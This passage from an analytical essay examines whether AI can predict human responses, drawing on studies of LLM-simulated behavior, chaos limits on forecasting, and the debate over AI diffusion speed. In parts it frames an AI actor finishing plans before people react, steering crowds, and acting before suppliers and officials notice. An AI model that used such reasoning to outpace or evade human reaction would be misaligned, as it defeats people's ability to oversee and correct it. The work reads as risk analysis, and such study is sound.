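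Such a simulation may still be wrong about how people would respond to a change. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 interventions to encourage concern about the climate. The simulated answers were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, only slightly worse than ordinary regressions, which were off by 23 to 24. But the simulated effects of the interventions were off by about 9 points, twice the error of the regressions.

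When Li and Ji showed the models examples from similar respondents, the models' individual answers became more realistic, but their predictions of effects became less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. One model's error in predicting what people would actually do rose from 8.4 points to 44.2.

The models seem to have inferred actions from opinions. The correlation between belief in climate change and action on it was only 0.11 among real participants, but 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini. It rose to 0.75 when Li and Ji asked the model to reason from people's values to their behavior. Li and Ji used three small models that are well behind today's best, so the size of the errors may be out of date. Their finding still suggests that a planner could check a simulation against how people behave now, find it very accurate, and have no idea how badly it predicts their response to something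 new.

Further training on data from experiments can help language models predict human behavior. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model was trained further on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Its predictions for studies it had never seen then matched the real range of responses 26% better than before. But studies that are new to a model can still resemble the ones it was trained on. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) tested predictions based on language models under experimental conditions unlike those in the data, and found that they could be badly wrong, sometimes even reversing the true relationship. The method had picked up accidental patterns, which the usual checks didn't reveal.

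### Could an AI predict how expectations change?

In most older economic simulations, people follow fixed rules, so the Lucas critique applies in full. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) argue in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* that people simulated by a language model are less exposed to the critique, because the model can reason about changed circumstances.

In one experiment, 43 language models played an employer hiring a dishwasher. One applicant had a year of experience and asked for $12 to $17 an hour, and the other had none and asked for $13. A minimum wage of $15 raised every lower request to $15, so the inexperienced applicant often lost the advantage of being cheaper. The models hired the experienced applicant more often under the minimum wage, even though nobody had given them a rule for it, much as real employers had in an earlier field experiment.

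The size of the response was less dependable than its direction. The minimum wage raised the average experience of the person hired by about one month, but when the researchers added that the typical wage for the job was $12, the increase was about three months. A planner could get the direction right but the size wrong by a factor of three because of a detail that seemed unimportant.

*ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) simulates households that have goals instead of fixed rules and learn how to pursue them under many different conditions. When the simulated government changes taxes, the households change how much they work and save. This is closer to what Lucas recommended, but the researchers have to specify what the households want, and if real people want something else, they will adapt differently.

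If simulations like these became accurate enough, an AI could predict how people would revise their expectations and plan for their new behavior, so it would have less need to finish before they adjusted. Some past cases suggest this is possible. Someone who understood why Austrians were getting rid of their crowns in 1922 might have predicted that they would want them back once the government's finances looked sound. The same reasoning would have led to a poor prediction in the United States after 1979, where people took about three years to believe the Federal Reserve had changed.

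Predicting a sudden collective change also requires knowing what people think others believe. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* says that evidence of language models predicting such perceptions is limited to controlled settings. Predicting these perceptions is harder than predicting people's own opinions. Horton and colleagues accept that no statistical method can guarantee good predictions in a new setting without a correct model of cause and effect. They advise researchers to test simulated people in related situations first, but an unprecedented action may have no close parallel.

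### Limits of foresight, and steering around them

AI may also run into limits that better models can't remove. The essay *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that even an arbitrarily intelligent system couldn't predict some things for long, because small errors grow exponentially in chaotic systems. Detailed weather forecasts, for example, become useless after about ten days.

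Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely makes the forecast useful for about ten more days, because ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand. Another thousandfold improvement adds only ten more. More intelligence therefore brings smaller and smaller returns, but forecasts over very short periods can still be excellent, which favors a fast actor. Barak and Edelman's similar argument has the same implication.

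Nobody knows how much chaos limits predictions of human behavior. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but it is not known whether the brain as a whole does. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behavior unpredictable. Even so, an AI might be able to predict what share of a crowd will do something without knowing which people will do it. In some chaotic systems, though, the overall statistics also change unpredictably.

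Readers of the essay replied that an intelligent agent doesn't need to predict everything, because it can steer toward situations it can predict. Expert pinball players can't calculate where the ball will go after many bounces, so they keep it where they can control it. Similarly, a city that can't predict where pedestrians will cross a road can put up a fence with one gap. This is a good reply to the claim that unpredictability makes intelligence useless, because an AI choosing among many plans could avoid those that depend on a difficult forecast.

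But another reader pointed out that influence over a chaotic system fades unless the agent keeps intervening, and that others who react faster can cancel its effects. They can also make themselves hard to predict by basing some decisions on random numbers. Unlike pinballs, people can also notice that someone is steering them and steer back, as the Uber drivers did.

Steering is also hard to combine with finishing before people react. The agent has to see how people have responded before it makes each correction, so it must wait as long as they take to respond.

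### Fast thinking and slow institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society slowly even if AI research speeds up without limit, because most benefits and risks come from using AI in the real world. They point out that the program AlphaZero needed only hours of playing against itself to learn board games, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on the road are dangerous. They expect similar limits on learning about society. To learn how people will respond to a new economic policy, an AI may have to try it on them, and societies are unlikely to let such experiments grow quickly.

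A group of forecasters disagree in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argue that the keenest users determine how fast AI spreads and don't wait for institutions. They cite surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. They also expect AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most, and AI companies can start using their own new models with little delay.

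On learning, they reply that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars have taken decades because those systems learned inefficiently from data. A more efficient AI could learn about society from history books and the hundreds of millions of daily conversations people have with chatbots.

The two sides are partly talking about different delays. An AI that learns efficiently needs fewer observations, and it may find patterns in existing records that people have missed. That weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that learning about society has to be slow. But if nobody has tried an action, the records contain little about how people would respond to it, and efficient learning can't make people respond sooner. The figures on doctors and lawyers show that millions of people can adopt a useful tool within a year or two. That is very fast for a technology, but people have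 sometimes reacted to a threat much faster, within hours or days.

Suppose a project takes 10 days of planning and 90 days of waiting for suppliers, officials and customers. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster finishes the planning in about 15 minutes, but the project still takes 90 days. The AI can save more time only by finding a plan that involves less waiting. Some tasks involve almost no waiting, which is why a company can retrain a spam filter in two hours.

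In the speed argument, the actor's time S includes time spent waiting for other people, so estimates of how fast an AI can think are a poor guide to S when a plan depends on them. The suppliers and officials the actor waits for might also notice what it is doing.
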